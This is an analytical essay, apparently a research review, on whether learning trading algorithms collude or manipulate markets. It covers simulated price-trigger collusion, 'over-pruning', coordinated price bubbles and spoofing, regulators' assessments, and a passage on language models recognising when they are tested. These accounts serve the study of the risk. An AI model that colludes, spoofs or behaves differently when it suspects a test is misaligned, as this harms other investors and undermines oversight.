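Two speculators who hold back need a way to deter each other from trading more. They can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price. In the example, a price of 1.50 means both held back, and 1.58 means one of them didn't. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter described how firms in this position can sustain collusion with a price-trigger strategy. Each firm holds back while the price stays near its collusive level, but competes for a while after the price strays too far.

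Dou and colleagues work out this strategy for their market. When the value is above average, the price that sets off punishment is any price above

$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid v] + \omega\lambda\sigma_u$$

The first term is the expected price if both speculators hold back. In the second term, $\lambda$ is the rise in price per unit bought and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' order, so $\lambda\sigma_u$ is the typical price movement that noise alone causes. The speculators tolerate $\omega$ such movements. If the price passes the threshold, they switch to competition in the next period with some probability, and may keep competing for a fixed number of periods. When the value is below average, the same rule applies in reverse.

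If $\sigma_u$ is 0.1, noise typically moves the price by 0.0002, so a speculator can easily tell that a jump from 1.50 to 1.58 came from a rival. Nobody could infer that from the same jump if $\sigma_u$ were 100, because noise would typically move the price by 0.2. The researchers prove that price-trigger collusion fails when noise is high, and also when information-insensitive investors have little influence, even if there is little noise trading. In the second case, the market maker tries to infer the asset's value from the orders it receives, so the speculators have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, and the price again mostly reflects noise.

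The simulations agree with the theory. At the low noise level, the researchers forced one of the trained algorithms to trade more for a single period. It made more money in that period and its rival made less. In the next period, both traded about equally aggressively and earned less than usual. Some of the punishment carried over into a second period, and then both held back again.

In another test, the researchers did not interfere with the speculators but added an unexpected amount to the noise traders' order, so that the price moved as if a speculator had deviated from the coordinated strategy. They tried amounts of about 0.25, 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent of a speculator's average order. On average, the algorithms ignored the smallest and reacted about equally strongly to the other three. This looks much more like a threshold than a gradual response, which would have grown with the amount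 added.

In the most convincing test, the researchers hid last period's price from the algorithms, and the score fell to zero. With the same market and menu of orders, the same algorithms learned to compete once they could no longer detect what a rival had done. Algorithms with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to the future, also colluded more, as expected if the threat of later losses keeps them from competing.

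Dou and colleagues give a heuristic, three-stage account of how a table of numbers can produce this coordination. They distinguish a modest price, which follows when both speculators hold back, from a large price, which follows when at least one trades aggressively.

1. Early in training, both algorithms trade mostly at random. Against a random rival, large orders earn more on average than small ones, so the table comes to favour large orders after any price.
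2. As random trading fades, both place large orders all the time. The price is always large and profits are at the competitive level, so the entries for this situation settle at a low value.
3. Occasionally both happen to place small orders, and the next period starts from a modest price. At first they trade aggressively there as well. But doing so leads straight back to the large price and its low value, so the entry for trading aggressively after a modest price keeps falling. The entry for holding back has hardly changed since the random phase, and eventually it is the higher of the two. Both algorithms switch, and holding back then pays well enough to keep its entry high.

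The algorithms still respond to a large price by trading aggressively. If a rival's order or a burst of noise later produces a large price, both algorithms trade aggressively, and this is the punishment. Neither algorithm has inferred that its rival caused the price, or that the threat of punishment is restraining its own trading.

The result depends on there being very little noise trading. At the low noise level, the noise traders' typical order is about 0.1 per cent of the size of a speculator's, by a rough calculation from the published settings. Price-trigger strategies remain the main mechanism only until that figure reaches 2 or 3 per cent. Adding speculators also weakens these strategies, and the score falls steadily as the number of speculators rises from four to nine.

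The algorithms' own settings also matter. Across 16 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the low-noise score ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers describe this as robustly high, which seems generous. The algorithms don't have to match, since two speculators with learning rates a hundredfold apart still scored 0.5 and 0.6. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview about the study, Goldstein says that similar algorithms make collusion easier but that it can arise without them.

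### Caution learned from bad luck

With much more noise, the speculators stop punishing each other but still earn more than they would if they competed. At a noise level of 100, where the noise traders' typical order is nearly as large as a speculator's, the baseline algorithms scored about 0.7. When the researchers again forced one of them to trade more for a period, it profited at its rival's expense, as before, but the rival did not respond.

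Dou and colleagues attribute this to a mechanism they call over-pruning. Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order, and the noise traders happen to buy heavily in the same period. The price jumps, the purchase loses money, and its entry in the table drops. Because the algorithm usually picks the action with the highest entry, it stops placing that order. It then gets no new results to correct the entry, which tends to stay too low. If the noise traders happen to sell heavily instead, the purchase earns an unusually large profit and its entry rises too high. But the algorithm then keeps placing the order, and ordinary results bring the entry back down.

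This affects large orders more because noise changes their profit more. When noise moves the price by a typical 0.2, the profit on 167 units changes by about 33, and the profit on 125 units by 25. Large orders therefore produce the worst results when the noise is unfavorable, so the algorithms drop them and both speculators end up trading cautiously. Occasional random exploration could in principle bring back a good order after an unlucky start, but exploration fades during training, and in a noisy market one more trial is often misleading too.

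The strength of the effect depends on how quickly the algorithm discounts old results. At the baseline learning rate of 0.01, a result loses half its weight after about 70 more tries of the same action in the same situation. At a rate of 0.1, this takes about seven tries, so one bad result matters far more. At 0.001, it takes about 700, and luck mostly averages out. When both speculators used the slow rate of 0.001, their score in the noisy market fell to 0.2.

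Picking orders at random from the menu would score about 0.68, so the baseline score of 0.7 might mean that the algorithms had learned very little, rather than that they had learned to be cautious. The scores of 0.8 to 0.9 at faster learning rates, and the rise in the score with noise, are better evidence of a bias towards small orders. But in this market the score also rose as the researchers added speculators, while their theory of the mechanism predicts that it will fall. They describe the result as consistent with the theory, but it is hard to see why.

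The over-pruning that raised the speculators' profits also caused a needless run on a simulated mutual fund in another study. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had Q-learning investors decide whether to withdraw their money, and all of them did, even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after a bad result and so never discovers that it was usually safe. Investors built on large language models never withdrew from a sound fund, although they were harder to predict when the fund's condition was middling. This suggests that over-pruning is a real property of Q-learning, but that its effects on a market could change a lot if firms use other kinds of algorithm.

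It also gives each firm a reason to build a better learner. In the noisy market, a speculator's score depended on both learning rates as follows.

| This speculator's learning rate | Score if the rival uses 0.001 | Score if the rival uses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (forgets slowly) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 (forgets quickly) | 0.1 | 0.8 |

An algorithm that forgets slowly earns more whatever its rival does, though it takes longer to train. If both firms follow that incentive, they end up at 0.2 each, and most of the collusion disappears. Dou and colleagues reply that the algorithms may avoid this outcome on their own. In one version of their experiment, each algorithm learned its own learning rate along with its trading strategy, and both tended to choose fast, crude learning, which raised their combined profits. In practice, though, the people who build a trading system choose such settings,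 and they would have to give up an obvious advantage to sustain the collusion.

Over-pruning counts as collusion under the researchers' definition, which requires profits above the competitive level and a way to gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. It would not count under a stricter definition discussed by Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, in which rivals collude only if a scheme of reward and punishment keeps profits high. Dou and colleagues aptly call the reward-and-punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity". A regulator would have to treat them differently, because hiding past prices would disrupt reward and punishment but do little about over-pruning.

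Some sessions end in one mechanism and some in the other at noise levels between the two extremes, very roughly 3 to 20, and the score is lowest there. If information-insensitive investors have little influence, only over-pruning appears, whatever the noise level.

### What happens to prices, and who pays

Both mechanisms make prices less informative because traders who know the asset's value trade less on that knowledge. In the worked example, the asset is worth 2, and its price reaches 1.67 under competition but only 1.50 under a cartel. The researchers measure price informativeness by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders' orders, and it falls when the speculators hold back. Holding back also reduces liquidity, which they measure by how little the market maker's position changes when a noise trader buys or sells one more unit.

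The losers depend on the noise level. These are average profits per period in three of the simulations, all with strong information-insensitive investors.

| Noise level | Each of the two speculators | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |

In the Wharton interview, Goldstein suggests that regulators could use such results to decide which investors to protect. He says noise traders become the main source of collusive profits when trading is very noisy. In the simulations, this holds at a noise level of 250, but at 100 the information-insensitive investors lose more than four times as much as the noise traders.

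Collusion causes only a small part of these losses. The speculators would profit without it because they know the value and the others don't. By the study's formulas, each would earn about 49 under full competition. Collusion accounts for about 10 of the 108 that the information-insensitive investors lose at low noise.

The speculators in the first study deceive nobody and only trade less than they would under competition, although the interview also describes the study as one of market manipulation "through collusive trading". Evidence that several algorithms can learn to manipulate a price together therefore has to come from the second study.

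### Pushing a price up together

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, summarises that study, which concerns a market where one period's trading affects the next. The market contains a few informed speculators, a group of positive-feedback investors, and arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against a mispricing but here are too constrained to eliminate it.

In an invented example, good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 102. The speculators together buy more than the news justifies, and the price reaches 103. The positive-feedback investors see the price rising and buy as well, which takes it to 106. The speculators then sell to these followers, and once they have finished selling, the price falls back to 102. The followers are left with an asset for which they paid up to 106. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes simulated price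 paths with this shape, in which the speculators amplify a real change in value and then unwind until the price returns to the value. The speculators can also sell hard after bad news, let the followers sell too, and buy back cheaply, which Dou calls a negative bubble.

One large speculator could attempt this alone, much as Mizuta's program did. According to Dou, several speculators who cannot communicate face two obstacles that ordinary colluders do not.

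The first obstacle is time inconsistency, where a plan that suits everyone at the start stops suiting them later. Suppose two speculators hold 100 shares each when the price is 106, and the followers will buy 100 shares at 106 and another 100 at 104. If the speculators sell at the same pace, each gets an average of 105 per share. If one sells everything first, it gets 106 per share and the other gets 104. So each wants to sell before the other, and the temptation is greatest when the bubble is large. A speculator who foresees this has less reason to join.

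The other obstacle is weak punishment. In the first study, speculators deter each other from trading aggressively because doing so would destroy a steady stream of extra profit. Here the extra profit comes from bubbles. When no large bubble forms, it is hard to penalise a speculator that failed to contribute, presumably because there is little profit to take away and because a small bubble might equally result from weak demand from the followers.

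Dou reports that the algorithms overcame both obstacles when feedback trading was strong. They used "compounded price-trigger rules", which Goldstein describes as similar to the first study's triggers but more complex. A single threshold on last period's price would not be enough, because the speculators need to coordinate both the buying phase and the moment of selling.

The simple Q-learners in the first study did not do this. Goldstein calls them reactive because they adjust only to what has already happened. The algorithms in the second study, which he calls "coupled Q-learning" or AI planning, have a planning module that predicts how present trades will change later conditions. These planners produced price paths that differed from those of reactive Q-learners and from those of speculators who did not collude.

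One likely reason is the delay between cost and reward. A speculator that buys above the asset's value is worse off until followers arrive, and it profits only once it has sold to them. A reactive learner has to complete this whole sequence by chance several times while its rivals happen to do the same, whereas a planner can predict the outcome. But manipulation itself doesn't require planning, since Byrd's spoofer had only a simple table. The hard part is probably timing both the purchase and the sale with rivals.

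Goldstein describes both studies as works in progress. If the second holds up, it extends the third level of feasibility, learning in a simulator, to manipulation by several algorithms at once. Its importance for real markets depends on how much money there follows price trends as predictably as the simulated investors do. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) appropriately presents the result as something AI speculators "could" do.

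### Goldstein's argument from the laboratory to the market

Dou and colleagues call their first study qualitative and a proof of concept, but Goldstein claims more for it. He begins by arguing that simulation is the remaining method, because economists have no theory that predicts how large learning algorithms will interact, and market data don't show which traders use which algorithms.

Goldstein then argues that simulation is unusually trustworthy here. Experiments usually raise doubts about external validity, the degree to which their results hold elsewhere, because people may behave differently in front of a researcher than they do at work. Algorithms are unlikely to behave differently in a simulation than in a real market, he thinks, because "they do not know the difference between the two". He concludes that the results are quite credible as a guide to real markets.

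Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Experiments on people fail to carry over mainly because people behave differently when they are in an experiment.
2. A trading algorithm cannot tell whether it is in a simulator or a real market.
3. An algorithm that receives the same inputs and rewards in both places will therefore learn the same conduct in both.
4. Trading firms use, or will soon use, algorithms that learn in the way the experimental ones do.
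5. Real markets give those algorithms inputs and rewards similar to the ones in the simulator.

Goldstein states the first two premises outright, and the third follows naturally from what he says. He supports the premise about firms by predicting that they will add reinforcement learning to the trading algorithms they already have, a step he considers only natural. He doesn't defend the premise about real markets, although the conclusion depends on it.

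A table-based algorithm whose only inputs are two values and a price cannot recognise a simulator, but an LLM agent might, because it reads text about its task and could pick up clues that the exchange is artificial. Researchers could test this by running the same agent twice on the same market data, described once as a simulation and once as live trading, and comparing its orders.

The premise about identical inputs is safe for a Q-learner, apart from random exploration, but it requires the inputs to be exactly the same. The first study's results show that a small difference can have a large effect. Removing one input ended the price-trigger collusion, and raising the noise replaced it with a different mechanism. The algorithm did not detect the change in either case.

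Testing the remaining premises requires data on firms and markets. The data on firms should show whether their systems learn by trial and error, whether they keep learning while they trade, how fast they forget, and whether they plan. Based on the experiments, the data on markets should show how large noise trading is relative to informed trading, how clearly a price reveals what rivals just did, how many informed rivals there are, and how strongly other investors chase a rising price.

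## The case that the results are products of the laboratory

Most sceptics accept what the simulated algorithms did but doubt that algorithms at a trading firm would do the same, because they think the conduct comes from how researchers built the experiments. Much of this criticism comes from research on software that prices ordinary products, where collusion has been simulated for longer than in finance. The criticism applies better to collusion between traders than to manipulation by a single trader.

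### The same algorithm in a different market

An experimental result can fail outside the laboratory because the subjects may act differently in an experiment, or because they may act the same way in surroundings that respond differently. Goldstein's argument that algorithms can't tell a simulator from a real market applies only to the first reason.

Byrd's spoofing algorithm earned most of its money from ten fast traders who relied on the order book. If its owner stopped its training and moved it to an exchange where nobody reacts to large bids below the best price, its table would still favour large bids. But the bids would no longer raise the price, so the owner would pay message charges for no gain and sometimes end up with unwanted stock.

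*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes a study in which reinforcement learners colluded in their training environment, but the collusion broke down when the researchers moved the learned policies to the market. Those algorithms presumably couldn't recognise an experiment either, so that inability doesn't guarantee that a result will carry over to the market.

Dou and colleagues varied their simulated market a good deal and still found collusion. Their market maker re-estimates its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods of data, and the results held up when they replaced it with another Q-learner. They also gave the speculators very little information, and price-trigger collusion got stronger when they added longer price histories or past order flows. So the result doesn't depend on a naive market maker or on one exact set of inputs. It still depends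 on conditions such as the amount of noise trading, and a simulation can't show what those conditions are on a real exchange.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that some language models can tell when they are being tested. This could bias a trading experiment in either direction. A model that recognises a test might avoid manipulation it would commit with real money, so the experiment would understate the risk. The experiment would overstate the risk if the model treated a simulated exchange as a game in which bluffing is fair.

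The wording of a task can change what a language model does. In *Ex Machina* (2026), Anand and colleagues asked language-model investors whether to withdraw money from a fund, then presented the same payoffs as an abstract choice between "Action A" and "Action B". The models were less likely to choose the equivalent of withdrawing in the abstract version. The researchers conjecture that financial wording triggers caution the models learned from training on human feedback. Goldstein's premise is therefore sound for the Q-learners he studied but doubtful for LLM agents.

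### Strategy or poor learning

High profits alone don't show whether two firms' algorithms have learned to collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) follows the usual practice of calling collusion genuine when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious when the algorithms merely fail to discover that undercutting would be more profitable.

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive outcomes among Q-learners come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication in the algorithms. They used the idea in the title of a 2024 paper with Nikolay Tchakarov, "Collusion by mistake". *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites supporting evidence from a standard pricing game, in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

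The mistake can also be permanent, because once exploration ends, an algorithm collects no more evidence about the prices it has stopped charging. *Learning to Charge More* analyses this for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. It gives conditions under which high prices persist after exploration ends, and a minimum probability that they arise. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes another route to high prices, called spontaneous coupling, in which the algorithms' learning becomes statistically linked even though neither deliberately responds to the other.

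Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel offer the most sustained critique in *Artificial Collusion*. In 2022 they examined how one much-discussed Q-learning algorithm works and found "no immediate reason for alarm". In the version that *Management Science* published online in June 2026, they argue that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in the trading experiments, a dollar earned 300 periods from now is worth less than a millionth of a dollar today, yet the algorithms took at least 20 million periods to settle. A firm could avoid the wait by training its algorithm in a simulator first, but it would then face the problem of transferring the learned policy to a different market.

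Researchers can test whether collusion is genuine by forcing one trained algorithm to deviate from its strategy for a single period, as Dou and colleagues did with their speculators. If its rival retaliates, and the retaliation costs the deviator more than it gained, then the threat of retaliation can explain why both held back. If the rival does not react, the deviator keeps a profit it could have made all along, and the threat of retaliation cannot explain why it held back.

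In the earlier two-speculator example, a speculator that deviated without being punished could raise its profit by 11 per cent in every period. If it doesn't deviate, the value in its table for the better order must be too low. Noise can easily hide a reaction in any single run, so Dou and colleagues averaged 10,000 simulated paths in each of their 1,000 sessions.

Several of the best-known results pass the test. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that their pricing algorithms punished a deviation for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation. The speculators in Dou and colleagues' experiments punished deviations in nearly every session when there was little noise trading, and in almost none when there was a lot. The sceptics are therefore right about the noisy market, and Dou and colleagues themselves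 call what happens there "artificial stupidity".

Passing the test shows that the rival reacts, but not that reacting is a good strategy. Economists often apply a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires that each trader still find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment when the time comes. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their low-noise result doesn't fully meet it. Their numerical checks suggest only that neither speculator could gain by slightly changing its own orders. An aggressive response to high prices in an algorithm's table might also be left over from early training. But collusion vanished in the run where they hid past prices, which ties the extra profit to the algorithms' ability to react.

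The learning critique weakens the manipulation results much less than the collusion results. Traders can collude by accident because they may hold back simply by failing to find a better option. Spoofing requires a particular sequence of orders, and a learner that has learned nothing will mostly trade at random and lose money. The comparable worry is that the sequence has some other cause. Mizuta tested this with a control run that switched off the program's effect on prices, and the manipulation disappeared. For the speculators who pushed a price up together, a convincing check would need one run without trend-followers and another in which the researchers force one speculator to sell early and watch the others.

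Another, more general reply is that customers pay the same high price whether the cause is strategy or error. That's true, but an error costs the firm money, so the firm has a reason to correct it.

### When rivals use different algorithms

In the main trading experiments, both speculators run the same algorithm with the same settings. *Artificial Collusion* criticizes pricing experiments for similarly requiring competitors to stick with a shared algorithm. Real firms choose their own systems and replace them when they find better ones.

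Dou and colleagues tested a mild difference between algorithms by giving the two speculators different learning rates. In the noisy market, the better learner took nearly all of the extra profit, and collusion mostly disappeared if both improved. In the quiet market, two speculators that both forgot quickly, with learning rates of 0.1, scored only 0.3 each on the scale from competition to cartel. When one of them used a rate of 0.01 instead, both scored 0.7, the same as a matched pair at 0.01. A speculator that lowered its rate further, to 0.001, scored only 0.5. So differences between the algorithms didn't ruin collusion in the quiet market, and past a certain point a speculator gained nothing by forgetting more slowly. However, choosing at random from the menu of orders would also score close to 0.7, so a deviation test on the mixed pairs would be better evidence than their scores.

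These speculators still had the same design and the same inputs. Larger differences between algorithms can disrupt collusion more. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), another review, describes an experiment that paired a deep Q-network with an ordinary Q-learner, which learns more slowly. The network exploited the Q-learner instead of colluding with it. The review adds that deep Q-networks seem to learn to collude faster than Q-learners, though with lower average profits. A better algorithm may therefore break up collusion when it is first introduced, but collusion may return once rivals have algorithms that are as good.

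One of two reasons Dou and colleagues give for expecting real firms' algorithms to be alike is that trading systems often rely on similar foundational models. They compare this to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. They have a point that nobody needs to plan the coordination. But firms can train the same base model on different data and for different goals, and even identical copies don't always act alike. Anand and colleagues gave 30 copies of one language model the same instructions, with the setting for random variation at zero, and the copies still disagreed about whether to leave a fund.

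The other reason is that upgrading might be self-defeating. If one firm adopts a superior algorithm, its rivals will have to follow, and everyone may end up with minimal profits. Dou and colleagues compare this to Robert Stambaugh's model of fund management, in which the first managers to acquire skill profit at the expense of the rest, but profits fall for everyone once many have it. The comparison seems to weaken their argument, because each manager in that model still wants to be among the first to acquire skill, whatever happens to the industry's profits later.

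### Language models in place of Q-learning

Most of the collusion experiments use Q-learning with a table. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* says there is little evidence that this method is particularly important or widespread, even in pricing. According to *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), much of the field answers that if simple algorithms can collude, more complex ones will be more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for collusion that rests on punishment, but it fails for collusion by mistake, because a better learner should make fewer mistakes.

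Anand and colleagues made a direct comparison of Q-learners and language models, though in a problem about runs rather than manipulation. A fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to redeem (withdraw their money now) or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays

$$\frac{N - W(1+\lambda)}{N - W}\,R\,\theta$$

where $N$ is the 50 investors, $W$ is the number who redeem, and $\theta$ is the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. The return $R$ is 2. The illiquidity $\lambda$ is 0.25, which means that the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.

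When $\theta$ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly 1.00 if 20 others redeem, and 0.79 if all 29 others redeem, so whether to stay depends on what the others will do. When $\theta$ is below 0.5, an investor should redeem whatever the others do, and when it is above about 0.77, she should stay whatever they do.

The Q-learners played 500,000 rounds in each of 25 training runs. The language-model investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1, and each made one decision based on a description of the problem.

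| Situation | Q-learners | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Investors know the fund's strength | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| The fund may also default and pay nothing, with the same average return | Most redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Investors see only an imprecise signal of the strength | Redeem more than theory predicts | Close to the theory |

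The language models were good at the arithmetic. With default risk, they correctly put the break-even point at 20 redemptions for a strength of 0.6. But they made different predictions about each other's choices. Some predicted that the others would stay, while others predicted a rush to redeem or treated the two choices as equally likely. This disagreement disappeared when each investor had its own imprecise signal. All 30 then predicted that everyone would redeem below some cutoff, and in one case 16 redeemed and 14 stayed only because their signals differed.

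The Q-learners' excessive withdrawals, which came from the hot stove effect, depended heavily on details of the experiment. When a default paid back 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the Q-learners no longer redeemed at strengths where staying was clearly right. Training length also mattered. At a strength of 0.8, the Q-learners first learned, correctly, to stay, then drifted back towards redeeming as defaults accumulated. Fast learners returned to redeeming early, while the slowest were still staying when training ended. A researcher who ended training sooner would have concluded that Q-learners handle default risk well.

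These results don't establish whether language models would spoof or collude, because no investor in the fund profits by misleading another, and a Q-learner that leaves a sound fund mainly hurts itself. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the kind of system from the effect of learning, since the Q-learners learned from experience and the language models did not. Anand and colleagues suggest studying systems that both learn and reason, as well as markets that contain both kinds of investor. Still, the experiment shows that a result for Q-learners can disappear when another kind of system faces the same payoffs, and that the other system can have a different problem.

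The best reply is that related conduct has appeared in several kinds of system. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), two types of deep reinforcement learner charged prices above the competitive level without being told to. Anand and colleagues cite work by Sara Fish and co-authors in which language models that set prices learned to collude. In simulated markets, a table-based learner, neural networks and a genetic search have all found some form of manipulation. The choice of system probably affects how often such conduct appears and what form it takes, but it is hard to attribute all the results to one algorithm.

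### Which objections defeat the claim

Simulated markets differ enough from real ones to refute Goldstein's claim that the simulations are already a credible guide to them. An algorithm can behave the same way in both and profit from manipulation only in the simulation. But this objection doesn't show that real markets are safe, because some of them may closely resemble the simulations.

In noisy markets, firms whose algorithms learn poorly might collude by mistake for a while, but they would not go on doing so. A firm that compared its algorithm with a better one would see how much money the mistake was costing and have an incentive to upgrade. This reasoning doesn't apply to price-trigger collusion in quiet markets, where replacing a fast-forgetting algorithm with a better one raised both speculators' profits. Nor does it apply to a lone spoofing algorithm, whose owner would replace it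 only with a more profitable one.

The remaining objections limit how widely the claim applies. Test awareness is a reason to distrust experiments on language models in particular, and the fund experiment is a reason not to extend results from one kind of system to another. How much these objections matter in practice depends on which systems trading firms use.

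## The case for withholding judgement: what is known about AI trading in use

Supervisors can ask trading firms what software they run, which academics usually can't do. In 2026, officials at the Dutch markets authority and the Bank of England mostly described what learning algorithms could do to markets and left open how often they do it. They considered the mechanism credible and some precautions worthwhile, even though nobody had measured its extent. This position is the easiest in the debate to defend, partly because it claims little, but it still depends on thin evidence about how firms use AI.

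### The Dutch authority's account

*AI in Capital Markets*, an exploratory study that the Dutch authority AFM published in April 2026, includes harm from self-learning trading algorithms among the eight risks it describes. The AFM attributes this harm to specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designer didn't want. In the AFM's example, a program trained to win a boat race ignored the finish line and drove in circles, because it could keep collecting bonus points that way.

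In trading, the AFM's main examples are tacit collusion and the kind of spoofing that Byrd's learner discovered. The AFM says collusion can arise through trial and error, but also because firms give their algorithms similar objectives or train them in biased environments. Its concern therefore covers collusion by mistake as well as collusion that depends on punishment.

In this part of its study, the AFM cites Dou and colleagues' work on simulated speculators, Calvano and colleagues' work on pricing algorithms, and a 2024 presentation by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas on spoofing by learning algorithms. It gives no example of a trading firm whose algorithm learned to manipulate. The study therefore shows that a supervisor finds the academic work believable, but it adds no independent evidence that what happens in the simulations also happens on real exchanges.

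The AFM also warns that generative AI could bring emergent misalignment into trading. This means that fine-tuning a language model, or training it further on a narrow task, can make it misbehave more broadly. The effect may well matter for firms that build traders out of language models, but spoofing doesn't require it. Byrd's much simpler learner spoofed without it.

Another of the eight risks, which the AFM calls order-flow exploitation, is easy to confuse with manipulation. Suppose a pension fund is buying 100,000 shares in pieces of 1,000. An adaptive algorithm may detect the steady buying, buy ahead of the fund, and sell to it at a higher price. The AFM points out that this needs no inside information. The fund pays more, but nobody has misled it about demand, and it would have kept buying whatever the algorithm did. Exploitation is probably easier to learn than spoofing, because the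 algorithm only has to predict the fund's orders, not change what other traders believe. A count of "harmful AI trading" that included exploitation could therefore be high even if autonomous manipulation were rare.

### The Bank of England talks mostly about herding

Herding means many traders do the same thing at the same time, for example because their models react alike to the same news. It can cause a crash even if every trader is honest and loses money. By contrast, spoofing may move a price by only a cent or two, and tacit collusion may make prices look unusually steady. Evidence that AI agents herd is therefore not evidence that they manipulate or collude, though official statements about "AI trading risk" often cover all three.

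Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, discussed how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024). According to a summary in Regulation Tomorrow, *boe speech monsters in the deep* (2024), he thought that an unconstrained profit goal could lead to collusion or destabilising behaviour. He also suggested that neural networks might learn the value of amplifying an outside shock, which resembles the price bubbles that Dou and colleagues later simulated. But Hall also said that these risks explained why firms were cautious about using neural networks to trade.

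In October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). This is consistent with his speech, since a few algorithms could collude in one market without endangering the financial system.

The Bank of England's statements in 2026 began with herding. In a letter that MPs published on 16 April, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected their charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations, and that its tests of how AI agents might affect trading would focus on herding. The Financial Policy Committee also reached a conclusion about AI that month, which Breeden later cited, but it was about the growing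 use of debt to pay for AI infrastructure.

In *Agents of change*, a speech of 29 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In her view, agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if they drift from their original goals. The Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

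Breeden's argument comes closest to describing autonomous manipulation when it mentions drifting objectives, but an algorithm that learns to spoof for profit is still pursuing the goal its owner gave it. A firm that checked only whether the goal had changed would miss the spoofing. The AFM's notion of specification gaming fits this case better.

In July, the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) presented advanced AI mainly as a cyber and operational risk. Collusion came up again on 12 November, when Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, in the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee wrote that recent incidents had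 shown how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee thought such agents had so far seen limited use in systemically important functions. The committee was again concerned there about many agents acting on similar information.

The Bank's emphasis is reasonable for an institution whose job is to prevent financial crises, but its research may not address manipulation. Business Quarter describes Project Logos, a joint project with the BIS in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. Such a simulation could reveal manipulation only if the agents' orders moved prices, other traders reacted to those orders, and the researchers looked for agents that profited from the reaction. A study of herding doesn't need other traders to react to the orders or researchers to look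 for agents that profit from it.

### Three ways to use a learning model

Firms can say truthfully that they "use AI in trading" when their systems have very different chances of learning to manipulate.

| Use | What the model does | How it could come to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecasts prices or orders, while a person or a fixed rule decides what to send | Only through the person or rule that acts on its forecasts |
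| Choosing orders, with learning finished | Picks the size, price, timing or venue of orders by a strategy that no longer changes | By repeating manipulation it learned in training |
| Choosing orders while still learning | Does the same, but keeps adjusting its strategy to the results of its live orders | By discovering manipulation on the exchange |

A market maker's model might forecast that a share will rise by a cent in the next second, and a fixed rule might then raise the firm's quotes by a cent. The model never tests a large bid and learns from the result, however good its forecasts are. But it could still contribute to order-flow exploitation, since the rule can act on a forecast that a big buyer is about to return.

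Execution algorithms, which split a large order into smaller ones, are closer to those in the experiments. The AFM says that self-learning versions can adjust the pace and aggressiveness of trading to market conditions. These choices affect the price the client gets, so rewarding a model for a good price gives it an incentive to learn how other traders respond to its orders. Whether it could learn to spoof depends on the actions available to it. It might if it can place and cancel orders on both sides of the book, but not if it only decides how many shares to buy in the next minute.

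If an algorithm stops learning before it goes live, the firm can test the same strategy that will trade, though the strategy may still meet conditions that the test left out. If the algorithm keeps learning, passing a test is much weaker evidence of how it will behave next month, so the firm also has to monitor it. Continued learning isn't dangerous in itself; a forecasting model that updates every night, for example, still only makes forecasts.

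The published evidence rarely separates these uses. The AFM defines self-learning models as ones that take actions and learn from feedback, which describes a reinforcement learner. Elsewhere in the same study, it applies the term to systems that generate signals, improve execution or carry out surveillance. Even if self-learning algorithms may manipulate markets, widespread use of machine learning doesn't imply that potential manipulators are widespread unless the systems in wide use choose orders.

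### What firms report using

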